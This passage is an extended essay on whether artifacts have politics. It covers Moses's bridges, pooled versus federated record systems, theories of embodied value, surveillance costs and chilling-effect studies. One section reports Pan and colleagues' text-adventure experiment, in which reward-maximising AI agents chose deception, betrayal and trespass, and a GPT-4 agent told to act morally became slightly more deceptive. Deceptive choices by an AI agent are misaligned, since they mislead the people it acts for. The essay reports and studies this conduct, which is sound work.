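A false story weakens the design claim more, because that claim is partly about history. If Moses tried to exclude people by design and mostly failed, the case suggests that it is harder to build a social order into a structure than Winner implied. Joerges believes that researchers could show similar failures for almost any building meant to control people. This goes too far, since walls and locked gates often work as intended. Winner's essay also discusses the factory, the harvester and the inaccessible buildings, which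 don't depend on the bridges. The bridges take up three paragraphs of the essay, as the historian James Sumner noted in the same mailing-list discussion.

Winner told Joerges in an interview, "I am not interested in theories, I am interested in moral issues," and said that the bridge story was about political choices. This is only a partial answer, because anyone who wants to choose better designs needs to know whether design makes the difference described in the story.

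### Does the politics lie in interpretation?

Constructivists have a more general objection to the design claim. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, proposed that sociologists study artifacts as social constructs, as they already did scientific facts. On this approach, what an artifact is depends partly on the people who deal with it. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, for instance, was a thrilling machine to athletic young men and a dangerous one to many other people. Woolgar (1991) applied the idea to Winner, objecting that he treats one effect of the bridges as definitive when people can dispute what the effects were.

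The French sociologist Bruno Latour located the politics in the connections between things. A nine-foot clearance has nothing to do with race in itself, and Joerges, explaining Latour's view, notes that the bridges stop luxury buses too. They could discriminate against Black New Yorkers only because buses were tall and Black New Yorkers were less likely to own cars. Joerges himself argues that power lies in the rules about who may use a place and who may speak for it, and hardly ever in its physical form.

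We can test Joerges's position by imagining that the rules change. If New York opened its parkways to buses, a twelve-foot bus would still not fit under a nine-foot bridge. The low bridges would therefore keep buses out even after the rules changed, which is what Shapiro said they were for. An object can also affect people who don't interpret it. Brey (2005) recounts Latour's example of hotels that attach heavy weights to room keys so that guests will leave the keys at the desk. Guests find the weight a nuisance to carry even if they never think about what it means.

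Winner himself replied in 1993 that constructivists explain how one design came to prevail but seldom study its effects on people, according to AcaWiki's summary, *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*. He also argued that they concentrate on the groups that took part in the choice, and so miss people who had no say but must live with the result. This is a serious gap in research on surveillance. A study of how a police force and a software company agreed on a system could be thorough and never mention the people whose records the system holds.

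The constructivists are right that nobody can infer a bridge's politics from its height alone, since the same bridge would exclude no one if buses were lower. But the design claim allows for this, because it is about what a design does in a particular community.

Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, add an argument about time. They borrow the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's idea that built things both join and separate people, as a table does those sitting around it. On this reading, Moses's bridges not only blocked buses but also helped to make a world in which segregated beaches seemed normal, and they could do so only because they stayed in place. They argue that social media algorithms, which continually readjust to what users do, must have politics in a different way because they have no fixed design.

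If that holds for surveillance systems, Pitt's demand for evidence becomes harder to meet, because an inspection in March may reveal little about the system in June. But it holds only for parts of them. Cameras, stored records and data models are about as stable as bridges, and a face recognition model usually stays the same until the supplier releases a new version. A risk score that the software keeps retraining on new arrests is much closer to what they describe. An inspector would need to see its outputs over months, not just its current settings.

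They also blur Winner's two claims. They call the bridges political because the bridges correspond to, or "require", certain political relationships. Winner counted the bridges among the flexible cases and used "require" for a stronger claim.

### Technologies that require a political order

The claim that some technologies are inherently political is older than Winner. In 1872 Friedrich Engels argued against anarchists that authority would survive any revolution, because the steam engine in a cotton mill sets the pace of work and the workers must keep to it, whoever owns the mill. Plato thought that a ship at sea needs one captain and an obedient crew. Winner accepts some arguments of this kind, but separates questions that people often treat as one.

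A technology requires a social arrangement if it can't work in practice without it, as a car can't move without wheels. It is strongly compatible with an arrangement if the two fit well but the technology could work without it. Either relation can concern how people organise the system itself or how they organise the society around it. Winner's examples fall into four groups:

| | Inside the system | In the wider society |
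|---|---|---|
| Required | The atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command | Plutonium fuel, critics say, would need extraordinary policing |
| Strongly compatible | Large railways suit centralised management | Solar energy, its advocates say, suits local democratic control |

Winner's most convincing case is the atom bomb. Any state that keeps such weapons, democratic or not, must stop individuals from firing them on their own initiative. But this requirement applies only within the weapons programme, and Winner says that democracies must try to stop such control from spreading.

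Plutonium is a harder case. Reactors produce it, and operators can recycle it as fuel, but terrorists could steal it to make a bomb. Winner cites the legal scholar Russell Ayres, who feared in 1975 that governments would respond with background checks, informers and wiretaps, and that after a theft the case for searching the whole country would be overwhelming. Winner concedes that none of these measures is required in an absolute sense. The argument is a prediction about how people will reason once the plants exist. The record since then does not support its strongest versions. The environmentalist Denis Hayes had suggested that safe reliance on nuclear power might be possible only in a totalitarian state, but France has remained a democracy while generating most of its electricity from nuclear power for decades and recycling plutonium since the 1980s.

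Winner was also cautious about solar energy. A household can put panels on its roof, or one company can control a desert full of them, so their political effects depend on how people organize their use. The business historian Alfred Chandler had shown that large railway networks developed alongside managerial hierarchies. Winner took this as good evidence that the two are compatible but left open whether the hierarchy is necessary, since worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia suggested that other arrangements might work.

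A claim that a technology requires something is incomplete without a description of what the technology has to do. Winner's example is a ship, which needs a captain at sea but only a caretaker in dock. One can test such a claim by holding the task constant and looking for another arrangement that performs it without unacceptable drawbacks.

### Does joining records require central control?

Data fusion is a good test, because people often assume that joining a population's records means handing them all to one authority. Suppose the police, tax office, health service and vehicle registry each hold records on the same million people. In a pooled design, all four copy their records into one store run by one body. In a federated design, the records stay where they are. The software sends each search to the four holders, each applies its own access rules, and the software combines what they return.

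Looking up a named person works in both pooled and federated systems. Searches that combine characteristics are harder. Detectives might, for example, want to find everyone who owns a grey van and received hospital treatment for burns in March. The registry lists 20,000 van owners, the health service lists 300 patients, and six people are on both lists. In the pooled store, an analyst sees only those six names. In a crude federated system, someone has to compare the two lists and so sees 20,294 people, which is worse for privacy. A better method, private set intersection, lets two holders find the names they share without showing each other the rest. Its basic form finds only exact matches, so a "Jon" in one file would not match a "John" in the other. Weighing partial matches, as entity resolution does, is possible across separate holders but more difficult.

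Link analysis takes more messages when the data is split among four holders. If everyone has 20 links, finding a suspect's links takes one query to each holder, and finding the links of those 20 people takes another 80. A search that took one request in the pooled store takes 84, and a third step outward would bring the total to 1,684. Computers can handle that easily, but now each holder can count the requests and refuse them.

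By Winner's test, then, joined searches do not require a central store. Pooling is faster and makes fuzzy matching easier, and it spares the data holders from having to agree on formats and keep their own systems running, as they must in a federated system. These are real advantages, but they don't make a central store a practical necessity in the way that a chain of command is for a bomb.

A pooled store needs one set of rules. Somebody must set the threshold for joining two people's records, decide who can see what, and hold the administrator's accounts. A board on which all four bodies sit could do this, so even a pooled store doesn't strictly require a single ruler. But it is strongly compatible with one, because a person who gains control of the body that runs it gains control of the whole store. Suppose any official would refuse an improper search 30% of the time. With one gatekeeper,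 70% of improper searches succeed. If a search needs records from all four holders and each decides independently, only about 24% succeed (0.7⁴).

The lower figure depends on the four holders acting independently. If one minister can give orders to all of them, or a law obliges them to answer every police query automatically, the figure rises back towards 70%, even though the records have not moved. So the political difference depends less on where the records are kept than on whether anyone outside the searching body can refuse a search. This falls under the design claim, because the people who build and commission the system can decide it either way, and Winner's list of such choices already includes "modes of access".

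Supporters of pooling often reply that refusals slow investigations down. Winner noticed how easily practical objections like this, such as "that's no way to run a railroad", end an argument. But pooling is not always more practical, because a copied record can go out of date while a query to the original holder returns the current one. Separation also does not help by itself. Odyssey and eWarrants were separate programs in North Carolina, but one court administration ran both, so Spruill faced the errors that come from poorly connected systems without the protection of a second body that could refuse.

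## What it takes for an artifact to embody a value

Anyone who rejects the strong neutrality thesis still has to say which artifacts embody values, and which values they embody. Neither an artifact's uses nor its designers' intentions are enough on their own to settle this. If artifacts embodied every value that their use served, a bread knife would embody murder because someone once used one to kill. If they embodied whatever their designers hoped to achieve, a pacemaker so badly designed that it killed patients would embody care for human life.

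Kroes and van de Poel (2014) avoid both mistakes in *Can technology embody values?*, a chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*. The intended value is what the designers aim for, and the realized value is what results when people use the artifact. The embodied value is the artifact's potential, because of its design, to realize a value in suitable circumstances. Kroes and van de Poel wanted to defend value-sensitive design, in which engineers plan for moral values such as privacy from the start. That approach would make no sense if artifacts could not embody values.

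### Designing an artifact for a value

On their account, an artifact embodies a value if it meets two conditions:

1. Its designers designed it for that value.
2. Its designed properties can achieve the value, or contribute to it, in appropriate circumstances.

The artifact must also serve the value because of its design, not by luck. The bread knife fails the first condition with respect to murder, and the pacemaker fails the second with respect to saving lives. A sea dike meets both with respect to safety, because its function is to prevent floods, which is almost the same as keeping people safe from them.

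The definition covers only things that are good for their own sake, such as safety, and excludes usefulness. The value must also result from the design. A mother's wedding ring may be precious for its own sake, but its value comes from who wore it rather than from the jeweller's design.

Under Kroes and van de Poel's test, something has a value if people have reasons to respond to it positively and those reasons come from the thing itself. If you promise to give a friend a vase tomorrow, you have a reason to protect it today, but that reason comes from your promise, not from the vase. A speed bump passes the test because it exists for road safety, which gives drivers a reason to slow down besides avoiding the jolt. A hygrometer, which measures humidity, fails even if a museum uses it to protect paintings, because hygrometers aren't made for that purpose and using one elsewhere isn't misuse.

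Unintended harm is a problem for this account. Cars pollute because of how engineers design them, but no engineer designs a car in order to pollute. Kroes and van de Poel set such properties aside, which is reasonable if the aim is only to refute the strong neutrality thesis, but their definition then leaves out much of what worries critics of technology. Heyndels reports another objection, from the philosopher Michael Klenk, that if only the original designers' intentions count, the value an artifact embodies can never change, however people come to use it. Van de Poel has since suggested that users who work out a new way to use something and pass it on to others are in effect redesigning it.

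### Features with only one justification

Miller's principle relies less on designers' intentions. According to Miller, an artifact may be said to embody the value in a value-laden function if it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively and those features have no other reasonable justification. Miller's example is a claim that Apple's iPhone XS smoothed wrinkles and blemishes in selfies. If part of the phone's chip were useful only for this smoothing, the chip would embody a view about how faces should look.

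Miller discusses a much grimmer example from the philosopher Eric Katz's study of the Nazi death camps. The furnaces there had a combination of features that no ordinary funeral would call for. They had more chambers than ordinary crematorium furnaces, so that they could burn bodies faster. They had no ornament and did not keep the ashes of different people apart.

An investigator can apply this principle without knowing what the designer was thinking, by listing the possible justifications for a feature and checking which ones hold up. It also gives Pitt a way to distinguish between numbers on a blueprint, because the height of an overpass would matter if only a wish to exclude buses could justify it. But low bridges are also cheaper, so the principle does not apply to Moses's overpasses even if he was as prejudiced as Caro believed. Bars between the seats of a bench raise the same problem,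 because they also help older people stand up. A city that wants to drive homeless people away can therefore avoid the principle by citing a respectable reason that had nothing to do with its decision.

Miller offers the principle only as a sufficient condition and concedes that it misses two cases. One is an HP camera that, in a widely watched 2009 video, followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's. The other is early colour film, which captured pale skin much better than dark skin; the card that laboratories used to calibrate colours showed a white woman. Neither product had a feature meant to exclude anyone, but Miller thinks both reveal what their makers tacitly assumed about their customers. Miller must therefore believe that some artifacts embody values in a way the principle does not describe.

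### Functions that nobody intended

Heyndels covers such cases by widening the idea of a function. Some functions explain why a thing exists, or why people keep making it. Philosophers call these aetiological functions. The heart's pumping is the standard biological example, since it explains why animals have hearts. A system function is merely something that a thing contributes to a larger system, whether or not this explains its existence. Either type can be intended or unintended, which gives four possibilities:

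| | Intended | Not intended |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why the artifact exists | Sea dikes exist to prevent floods | Totem poles survive partly because they strengthen a tribe's identity |
| Contributes to a larger system | Dikes work with canals and pumping stations to control water | The HP camera adds to existing social inequality |

Intended functions can come from designers or users. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not invent dynamite to kill people, but its usefulness for killing helps explain why people kept making it. Heyndels therefore counts killing among dynamite's functions.

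An artifact can have a function without embodying the corresponding value. Heyndels's test for intended functions counts most of the later uses as well as the original purpose, so a well-meant invention that people mostly used for evil could come to embody something its inventor never intended. This answers Klenk's objection about change. For unintended functions, Heyndels argues that an artifact that helps sustain social inequality goes against fairness, whatever its makers intended.

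The difficulty is that almost everything contributes to some larger system. Heyndels points out that a water bottle on someone's desk contributes to that person's company and to the global economy. If the company makes torture equipment, the bottle contributes to torture. Heyndels avoids such results by focusing on harmful inequalities, but this only limits which harms matter and leaves open how large or direct a contribution must be.

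### The same cases compared

The table below applies the accounts to five artifacts. Some verdicts are the philosophers' own, such as Kroes and van de Poel's on the knife and the dike. Others come from applying the philosophers' definitions to cases they did not discuss.

In an imaginary example, a company copies billions of photographs from public web pages without asking the people in them, and sells police a face-search engine that looks through the photographs for matches to any face.

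| Artifact | Kroes and van de Poel | Miller | Heyndels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | No moral value | No verdict, since cutting is not a value-laden function | No moral value, since people mostly use it to cook |
| Sea dike | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Bench with bars to stop people sleeping | Exclusion of homeless people, if the designers meant this and the bars work | Exclusion, unless the bars have another good justification | Exclusion, and the bench also adds to a wider system of exclusion |
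| Dynamite | Safety in handling, but not killing | No verdict on killing, since blasting rock justifies the same features | Killing is a function, but probably not an embodied value |
| Face-search engine | Public safety, if it works; disregard for consent on one description of its aim | Disregard for consent | Depends on how police use it and whom its errors harm |

The accounts agree about the dike because its function is hard to tell apart from the value it serves. Dynamite is a less obvious case. Nobel developed it as a form of nitroglycerin that was safer to handle, and it is, so Kroes and van de Poel's definition implies that dynamite embodies safety. That sounds odd only because most of us think of dynamite in terms of what it can destroy. On Heyndels's account, what dynamite embodies depends on how it has been used. If most of it has gone to mines and building sites, it does not embody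 killing, but it could come to do so if it were used in a long enough war.

How Kroes and van de Poel's definition applies to the face-search engine depends on how one describes the company's aim, and the definition does not settle which description to use. If the aim is to help police solve crimes, the lack of consent is a known but unintended side effect, like a car's pollution. But the product exists to identify people who never agreed to be identifiable, and on that description the offence against privacy is as closely tied to the engine's function as safety is to a dike's.

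Miller's principle gives a clearer answer. Identifying strangers without their cooperation is a value-laden function, and the engine can't perform it without a gallery of people who never enrolled, because a gallery of volunteers would rarely contain the stranger. The company could reply that catching criminals justifies identifying strangers, but the gallery would still have no other use.

Consent can also matter earlier, when developers train the software to compare faces. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) suggests that a system could be laden with the value of privacy if its training data came from people who consented. But consent alone doesn't seem to show this, because two companies could train equally good face-matching models, one with consent and one without, and an officer could not tell their results apart. The company that trained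 without consent may have committed a serious wrong, but that wrong would be part of the model's history and not necessarily of its design. The gallery is different because the police can find only people whose photographs are in it.

### Systems that learn and choose

Unlike a dike, which stays more or less as its builders left it, many AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and some keep learning after deployment. Van de Poel argues in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* that this makes them harder to control than older systems and more prone to unintended consequences. A definition of embodied value based on design has to allow for this. A system designed to treat two groups equally may stop doing so after developers retrain it on new data, even if nobody intended the change. Van de Poel accepts that an AI system can lose the values its designers gave it, and concludes that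 people must keep monitoring and redesigning it.

Van de Poel also applies the definition to whole systems, including their staff and the rules the staff follow. Such a system can embody a value even if people designed only some of its parts for that value, as long as the system serves the value because of those parts. On this view, strict access rules could make a police database embody respect for privacy even if the search software does nothing to protect it. If officers ignored the rules, the database would still embody the value but not realize it.

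Swoboda and Lauwaert think the more important difference between AI and older technology is that some AI makes decisions. A bridge has no values on Pitt's definition because it neither prefers anything nor acts. But an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal with little supervision, ranks its options and selects one. They argue that if a moral value shapes the ranking, the agent embodies that value. A cash machine that always shows the right balance acts in line with honesty, but it doesn't embody honesty because nothing in it represents that value.

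They illustrate this with a 2023 experiment by Pan and colleagues, who ran AI agents through 134 text adventure games in which each scene offers several choices. The researchers had labelled the choices for 13 kinds of wrongdoing, such as killing, stealing and deception. An ordinary agent learns to pick whatever earns the most points. To make the agent more moral, they added a language model that scores how immoral each action is, and lowered the expected reward for immoral actions. Suppose that stealing a book is worth 10 points and paying for it is worth 6. The agent will pay if the penalty for stealing is 5 points, but will still steal if it is 3.

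The agent with this "artificial conscience" did better than the ordinary one in ten categories and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. The team also gave an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 written instructions to behave morally. It improved in every category except deception, where it was slightly worse.

This experiment partly answers Pitt's challenge to point to where we see the value. In the artificial conscience, an engineer can point to the size of the penalty, which determines how much honesty counts relative to winning. But Swoboda and Lauwaert go too far when they call the agents' decisions consistently aligned with moral values. The agents behaved better than others of the same kind, though they could still have behaved badly, and neither method reduced deception. The written instructions are also separate from the model. Another customer could tell the same model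 to be ruthless, so whatever value the agent embodied belonged to the model and its instructions together.

The experiment would not persuade Pitt either. Someone who thinks values require endorsement can say the agent "prefers" paying only in the sense that a thermostat "prefers" 20 degrees. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that AI is conscious, and treat a value as anything that ranks options in the right way. The agents' ability to choose therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which is still about what a value is.

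The argument covers few of the systems that police now buy. A face-search engine ranks photographs by similarity, which is not a moral ranking, so it is more like the cash machine. The argument would apply to an agent that decided which suspects officers should investigate first, if its developers had given it some representation of fairness. Without that representation, its choices could still be unfair, but we would need one of the other accounts to show that they embodied a value.

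### Do these accounts only describe the designers?

Critics can object that when we condemn an artifact such as a gas chamber, we may really be condemning the people who designed it. Kroes and van de Poel reply that we have separate reasons to condemn the object. If the Long Island overpasses had been too high to stop any bus, we could still disapprove of Moses's intentions but would have no reason to disapprove of the overpasses. Likewise, people might admire the intentions behind a pacemaker that doesn't work, but not the pacemaker.

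This shows that intentions are not sufficient for embodiment, but not that the object adds anything moral to them. Suppose two identical low bridges stop the same buses, but one was built by an official who wanted to keep Black visitors away and the other by an official who wanted to save money. On Kroes and van de Poel's definition, only the first embodies racism, and the entire difference is in what the two officials wanted. A defender of neutrality could accept every fact about both bridges and say that "embodies racism" just means that a racist built the bridge and it does what the builder intended.

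Kroes and van de Poel could answer that artifacts have a dual nature, so two bridges built for different purposes are not the same artifact. But this doesn't address the complaint of the people on the bus, which is the same for both bridges.

The objection has less force against Miller, because a feature with no reasonable justification except exclusion is suspect even if nobody knows who designed it. Miller also argues that embodiment makes a practical difference. If death camps were neutral, engineers would have to weigh the possible good uses of a camp against the bad ones before deciding whether to build it. If the camps embody evil, Miller thinks nobody should build them even in an extreme emergency, and gives the example of people considering gas chambers as a defense against flesh-eating zombies. The example is not very convincing, because someone who thinks the chambers are neutral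 can still refuse to build them on the grounds that the danger of misuse is overwhelming, and someone who believes they embody evil might still think survival matters more.

Heyndels's unintended functions avoid the objection altogether because they do not depend on anyone's purpose. People are still part of the explanation, though, such as an engineer who culpably failed to check for a foreseeable harm.

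### Harm that nobody intended

Unintended harm is probably the most important test for surveillance systems, because few developers intend to cause wrongful arrests. Costa and Andrade discuss face recognition programs that worked better on white people than on Black and Hispanic people. Pitt attributes this to the programmers' biases. Costa and Andrade reply that the programmers may have been unbiased and still produced an unfair program. They would judge the program by its goal, design and consequences, without insisting that it embodies a value.

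Under Kroes and van de Poel's definition, we cannot say that such a program embodies unfairness, because nobody designed it to be unfair. Van de Poel answers that it fails to embody fairness, and that its designers have a duty to redesign it once the harm is systematic. The duty seems right, but a hammer also fails to embody fairness, so this description does not distinguish the program from a hammer. Miller's principle doesn't cover these cases, as Miller concedes.

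Heyndels's account handles them best because it lets us say that the program goes against fairness, and evidence about error rates can show this. But the account needs a limit to exclude the water bottle. We could count an unintended contribution only if the harm recurs in normal use and a feasible design change would reduce it. Better training data would reduce a face recognition program's errors, but no change to the bottle would affect what the company sells.

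However, this limit does not exclude ordinary faults. If a hospital thermometer reads two degrees too low, nurses will keep missing fevers, and a better design would prevent this. The thermometer would then go against the value of health, although few people would call it value-laden. One could exclude faults that the makers could not have discovered, in line with Heyndels's emphasis on culpable ignorance. But then two identical programs could differ in value because one company had read the research on error rates and the other had no way to know of it, and the account would again depend on facts about the makers. Klenk instead drops intentions and looks at what an artifact makes possible for its users.

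## What systems make easy, and what being watchable does

Klenk's account depends on the idea of an affordance, a possibility for action that an artifact offers, or makes easier or harder, for a particular kind of user. The American psychologist James Gibson coined the word to describe how animals relate to their surroundings. The surface of a pond can support an insect but not a horse, and a ledge that is knee-high to an adult is a seat for the adult but a barrier for a toddler. An affordance therefore depends on both the thing and the creature, though for Gibson it exists whether or not the creature notices it.

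Don Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the term "affordance" into design in 1988 and cared more about what people think they can do than about what they actually can do. For example, people push a door that has a flat metal plate and pull one that has a handle. In 1991 the design researcher William Gaver named two ways that what people perceive can differ from what is possible. A hidden affordance is real but nobody can see it, like a door disguised as a bookcase, while a false one only appears to exist. A concealed camera lets its owner watch people who don't know it is there, and an empty camera housing makes people feel watched when nobody can see them.

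In *How Artifacts Afford* (2020), the sociologist Jenny Davis argues that affordances are a matter of degree. She uses six verbs to describe how strongly a design pushes its users. An online form with an optional box *requests* an answer, and one that won't submit until the user fills in the box *demands* it. When users initiate an action, the design may *encourage*, *discourage* or *refuse* it. It *allows* actions it neither helps nor hinders. Which verb applies depends on whether the user notices the feature, has the skill to use it and has the social or official standing to do so.

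A hypothetical number-plate system requires an officer with a login to give a reason for each search but accepts any text, discourages long searches by sending them to a supervisor, and does not show readings more than a year old. A clerk without a login cannot use the system at all. A driver cannot see or correct the stored readings, and may feel discouraged from parking near a clinic that has a camera outside.

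### From affordances to values

In 2021 Klenk objected that accounts based on function and designers' intentions make values hard to discover, because anyone who wants to know what values a camera embodies must first find out what its makers intended. Klenk starts instead from the claim that artifacts make certain actions more likely in given circumstances. How much more likely depends on both the artifact and the people around it, just as whether a food is delicious depends on both the food and the eater. People have reasons to value, or to object to, what an artifact makes more likely. Klenk concludes that artifacts embody values through these effects on action, called affordances, regardless of what anyone intended.

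This treats two identical low bridges the same way, whether a racist official or a thrifty one built them, which matches the complaint of the people on the bus. It also allows an artifact's values to change when its surroundings do.

But whether a tool makes an act likelier depends on what the tool is compared with. A tool has a morally interesting affordance when it makes a big difference compared with the next best means. A hammer makes crushing a skull likelier than bare hands do, but if that were enough, every heavy object would embody murder. Davis's scale helps a little, because a hammer allows the crime without encouraging it. Asking what people would use otherwise helps more. Taking hammers away would hardly change the number of murders, because people would still have bricks and pans.

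A defender of neutrality can still say that all this is only cause and effect. Storms make deaths more likely, and people have reason to object to them, but storms don't embody disregard for life. Klenk could answer that people make artifacts and can change them, so someone can act on an objection to an artifact. This doesn't fully settle what "embody" means, but the question matters less if both sides agree that a system predictably makes certain wrongs more common, because they then have the same reason to redesign it.

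The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek goes further, claiming that artifacts change the people who use them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his mediation theory refines the philosopher Don Ihde's view that technology mediates between humans and the world, and adds a moral dimension. In a passage that Miller quotes, Verbeek argues that a gun makes whoever holds it a potential gunman and the person opposite a potential victim, and that when someone is shot, the agency lies in the gun and the shooter together.

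Miller objects that people experience the same device differently. Miller never felt like a potential gunman, while Canada recalled knowing that continuing to carry the gun would sooner or later mean pulling the trigger. Miller also asks how people who know guns only from films could judge such claims. Davis's conditions explain the difference reasonably well, since Miller carried the rifle under orders in a non-combat job and Canada carried a gun on streets where fights were common. Verbeek could accept this, because the theory does not imply that the gun acts alone. The theory leaves open whether carrying a gun changed Canada or whether a teenager who had already changed decided to carry one. To find out, we would need to compare the same people with and without the device. Researchers have done something close to this for surveillance, but only for the people being watched.

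### What it costs to follow someone

Cost is a rough measure of how much easier a system makes surveillance. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what US federal agents spend on different ways of tracking a suspect. They were responding to *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in that case that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical".

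An agent costs about $50 an hour in pay and benefits. A single agent on foot is easy to spot or lose, so Bankston and Soltani assumed that a covert team needs five, at $250 an hour. Five cars with one agent each cost $275 an hour. A radio beeper on the suspect's car lets two agents in one vehicle follow from a distance, for a little over $105 an hour. A GPS device needs nobody on duty. Two agents spend an hour fitting it and an hour removing it, which costs $200, and the tracking service charges $40 a month. Phone companies would also supply a customer's location, at prices that varied widely in 2009.

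The table shows how many people a police force could follow around the clock for 28 days with $1 million.

| Method | Cost per person | People followed |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $184,800 | 5 |
| Five agents on foot | $168,000 | 5 |
| One car and a beeper | $70,760 | 14 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $2,800 | 357 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $800 | 1,250 |
| GPS device | $240 | 4,166 |
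| Phone location from Sprint | $30 | 33,333 |

Prices have changed since then, and the estimates leave out equipment and the cost of examining the data. The second omission matters a lot, because once sensors are cheap, the analyst's time is the main expense. If an analyst, also at $50 an hour, spends an hour a day on each person's movements, that adds $1,400 per person over the 28 days, and the same million covers only 609 people by GPS and 699 through Sprint. Analytics software reduces this expense. If it picks out the unusual movements and the analyst needs only one hour a month per person, the numbers rise to 3,448 and 12,500.

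Stored data can also show where people went before anyone suspected them. A phone company or a network of plate cameras may already hold a person's movements from last March. To get the same records with officers, a government would have had to follow everyone, which no realistic budget would cover. Bankston and Soltani quote the judge Richard Posner, who compared mass GPS tracking to hiring another 10 million police to tail every vehicle.

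Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new surveillance technique as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. They admit that the figure is somewhat arbitrary. The rule has another weakness as a measure of what systems make easy, because it compares each technique only with the one just before it. If four successive techniques each halved the cost, tracking would become 16 times cheaper without triggering the rule.

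### Does cheapness help good and bad uses alike?

A defender of neutrality can accept all these numbers. Cheap tracking helps police find a kidnapped child and also helps an officer stalk a former partner, so on this view it increases both good and bad uses without favoring either.

The old costs, however, did not limit all uses equally. Alito pointed out that only an unusually important investigation could have justified a month of constant tracking. Police forces were already willing to pay for it in the most serious cases. When the price falls from $184,800 to $240, it adds uses that someone considers worth more than $240 but less than $184,800. Many of these are good, such as catching a burglar who has robbed a dozen houses, but others are trivial or spiteful.

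Expensive methods also needed other people. Five drivers and whoever approved their overtime would all know about an improper operation, and any of them could refuse or report it. One person can run a plate search, which saves any investigator time but also helps a dishonest one act in secret. If the allegations in the Coweta County lawsuit are true, deputies used plate cameras to pursue a private grudge, which would have been hard to do with a surveillance team.

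This shows that making tracking easier does not necessarily help worthwhile and harmful uses equally. It does not show that easier tracking does more harm than good overall, which depends on how many of the new uses are worthwhile and will differ between police forces. Designers can also restore some of the effort where it does the most good. For example, requiring a second officer to approve each search takes an honest detective a few minutes and may stop a stalker entirely.

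### When people know they may be watched

Surveillance may also harm people even when no one misuses the data. The usual example is the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a circular prison with a central watchtower from which guards could see any prisoner at any time. The German Federal Constitutional Court applied similar reasoning to data. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the court as saying that someone unsure whether deviant behaviour is recorded "will try not to attract attention by such behaviour". Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful activities because they fear the consequences of being noticed. Many have doubted that researchers could measure this effect, because it would mean counting things people didn't do.

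In June 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data on internet users through a programme called PRISM. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, treated this as a natural experiment. Penney took a list of terrorism-related terms that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and found 48 matching articles on English Wikipedia. To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid them if the government were monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most topics were only mildly sensitive.

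The 48 articles received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Their monthly average fell by about a fifth after June 2013, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. An average can fall for many reasons, so Penney also fitted a line to the monthly totals that could break in June 2013:

views = *a* + *b* × (months since the start) + *c* × (0 before June 2013, 1 after) + *d* × (months since June 2013)

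Here *c* is the sudden change in views and *d* is the change in the monthly trend. Across all 48 articles, *c* was a drop of over 30%. The article on Hamas distorted this result. It usually had about 72,000 views a month, but it had more than 900,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, during wars in Gaza. Without it, the drop was just under 25%, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000.

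Penney then compared the 30 most sensitive articles with groups of articles that should not have worried anyone. The corrected figures allow for autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's total to resemble the previous month's.

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Corrected drop |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism (30 articles) | 26% | 25% |
| Domestic security agencies and related topics (23 articles) | 19% | 7% |
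| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% | not given |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | not given |

Views of the terrorism articles fell furthest, which supports a chilling effect, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison group. Subtracting the security group's uncorrected 19% drop leaves 7 percentage points, while subtracting the infrastructure group's drop leaves 24. Penney describes the 19% drop as statistically insignificant, but the paper's table gives it a p-value of 0.010. Only the corrected drop is insignificant, with a p-value of 0.508.

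The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) pointed out that the study counted only desktop views, while readers were moving to phones. That gradual move could explain part of the later decline, though not the sudden drop. The trends in Penney's comparison groups didn't change significantly, which partly answers this objection. Penney also acknowledged that people might have read the same material elsewhere.

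Later summaries sometimes go beyond the data. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney writes that the threat of NSA surveillance affected tens of millions of people. The 48 articles lost about 527,000 views a month, or between 7 and 8 million over the rest of the study period, and one reader can account for several views. A figure in the tens of millions therefore depends on the assumption that readers avoided many other articles too.

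### Newer evidence

Randomised experiments avoid some of these problems. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 827 Swiss internet users who answered up to 19 prompts over six weeks without knowing the study's real purpose. Each prompt came with a news article on a sensitive topic. In a random 70% of cases, the article also concerned data collection. For instance, one version reported on abortion bans in US states, and the other on women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans.

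After reading about data collection, the same people felt less comfortable sharing opinions online, by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of being comfortable searching for information on the topic fell by 13%, and their odds of disclosing personal information fell by 23%. These effects are small, and people who saw more such articles overall were not consistently less comfortable than those who saw fewer. The articles raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points, also on a five-point scale, so something else in them, such as the mention of a specific danger, may explain part of the drop in comfort.

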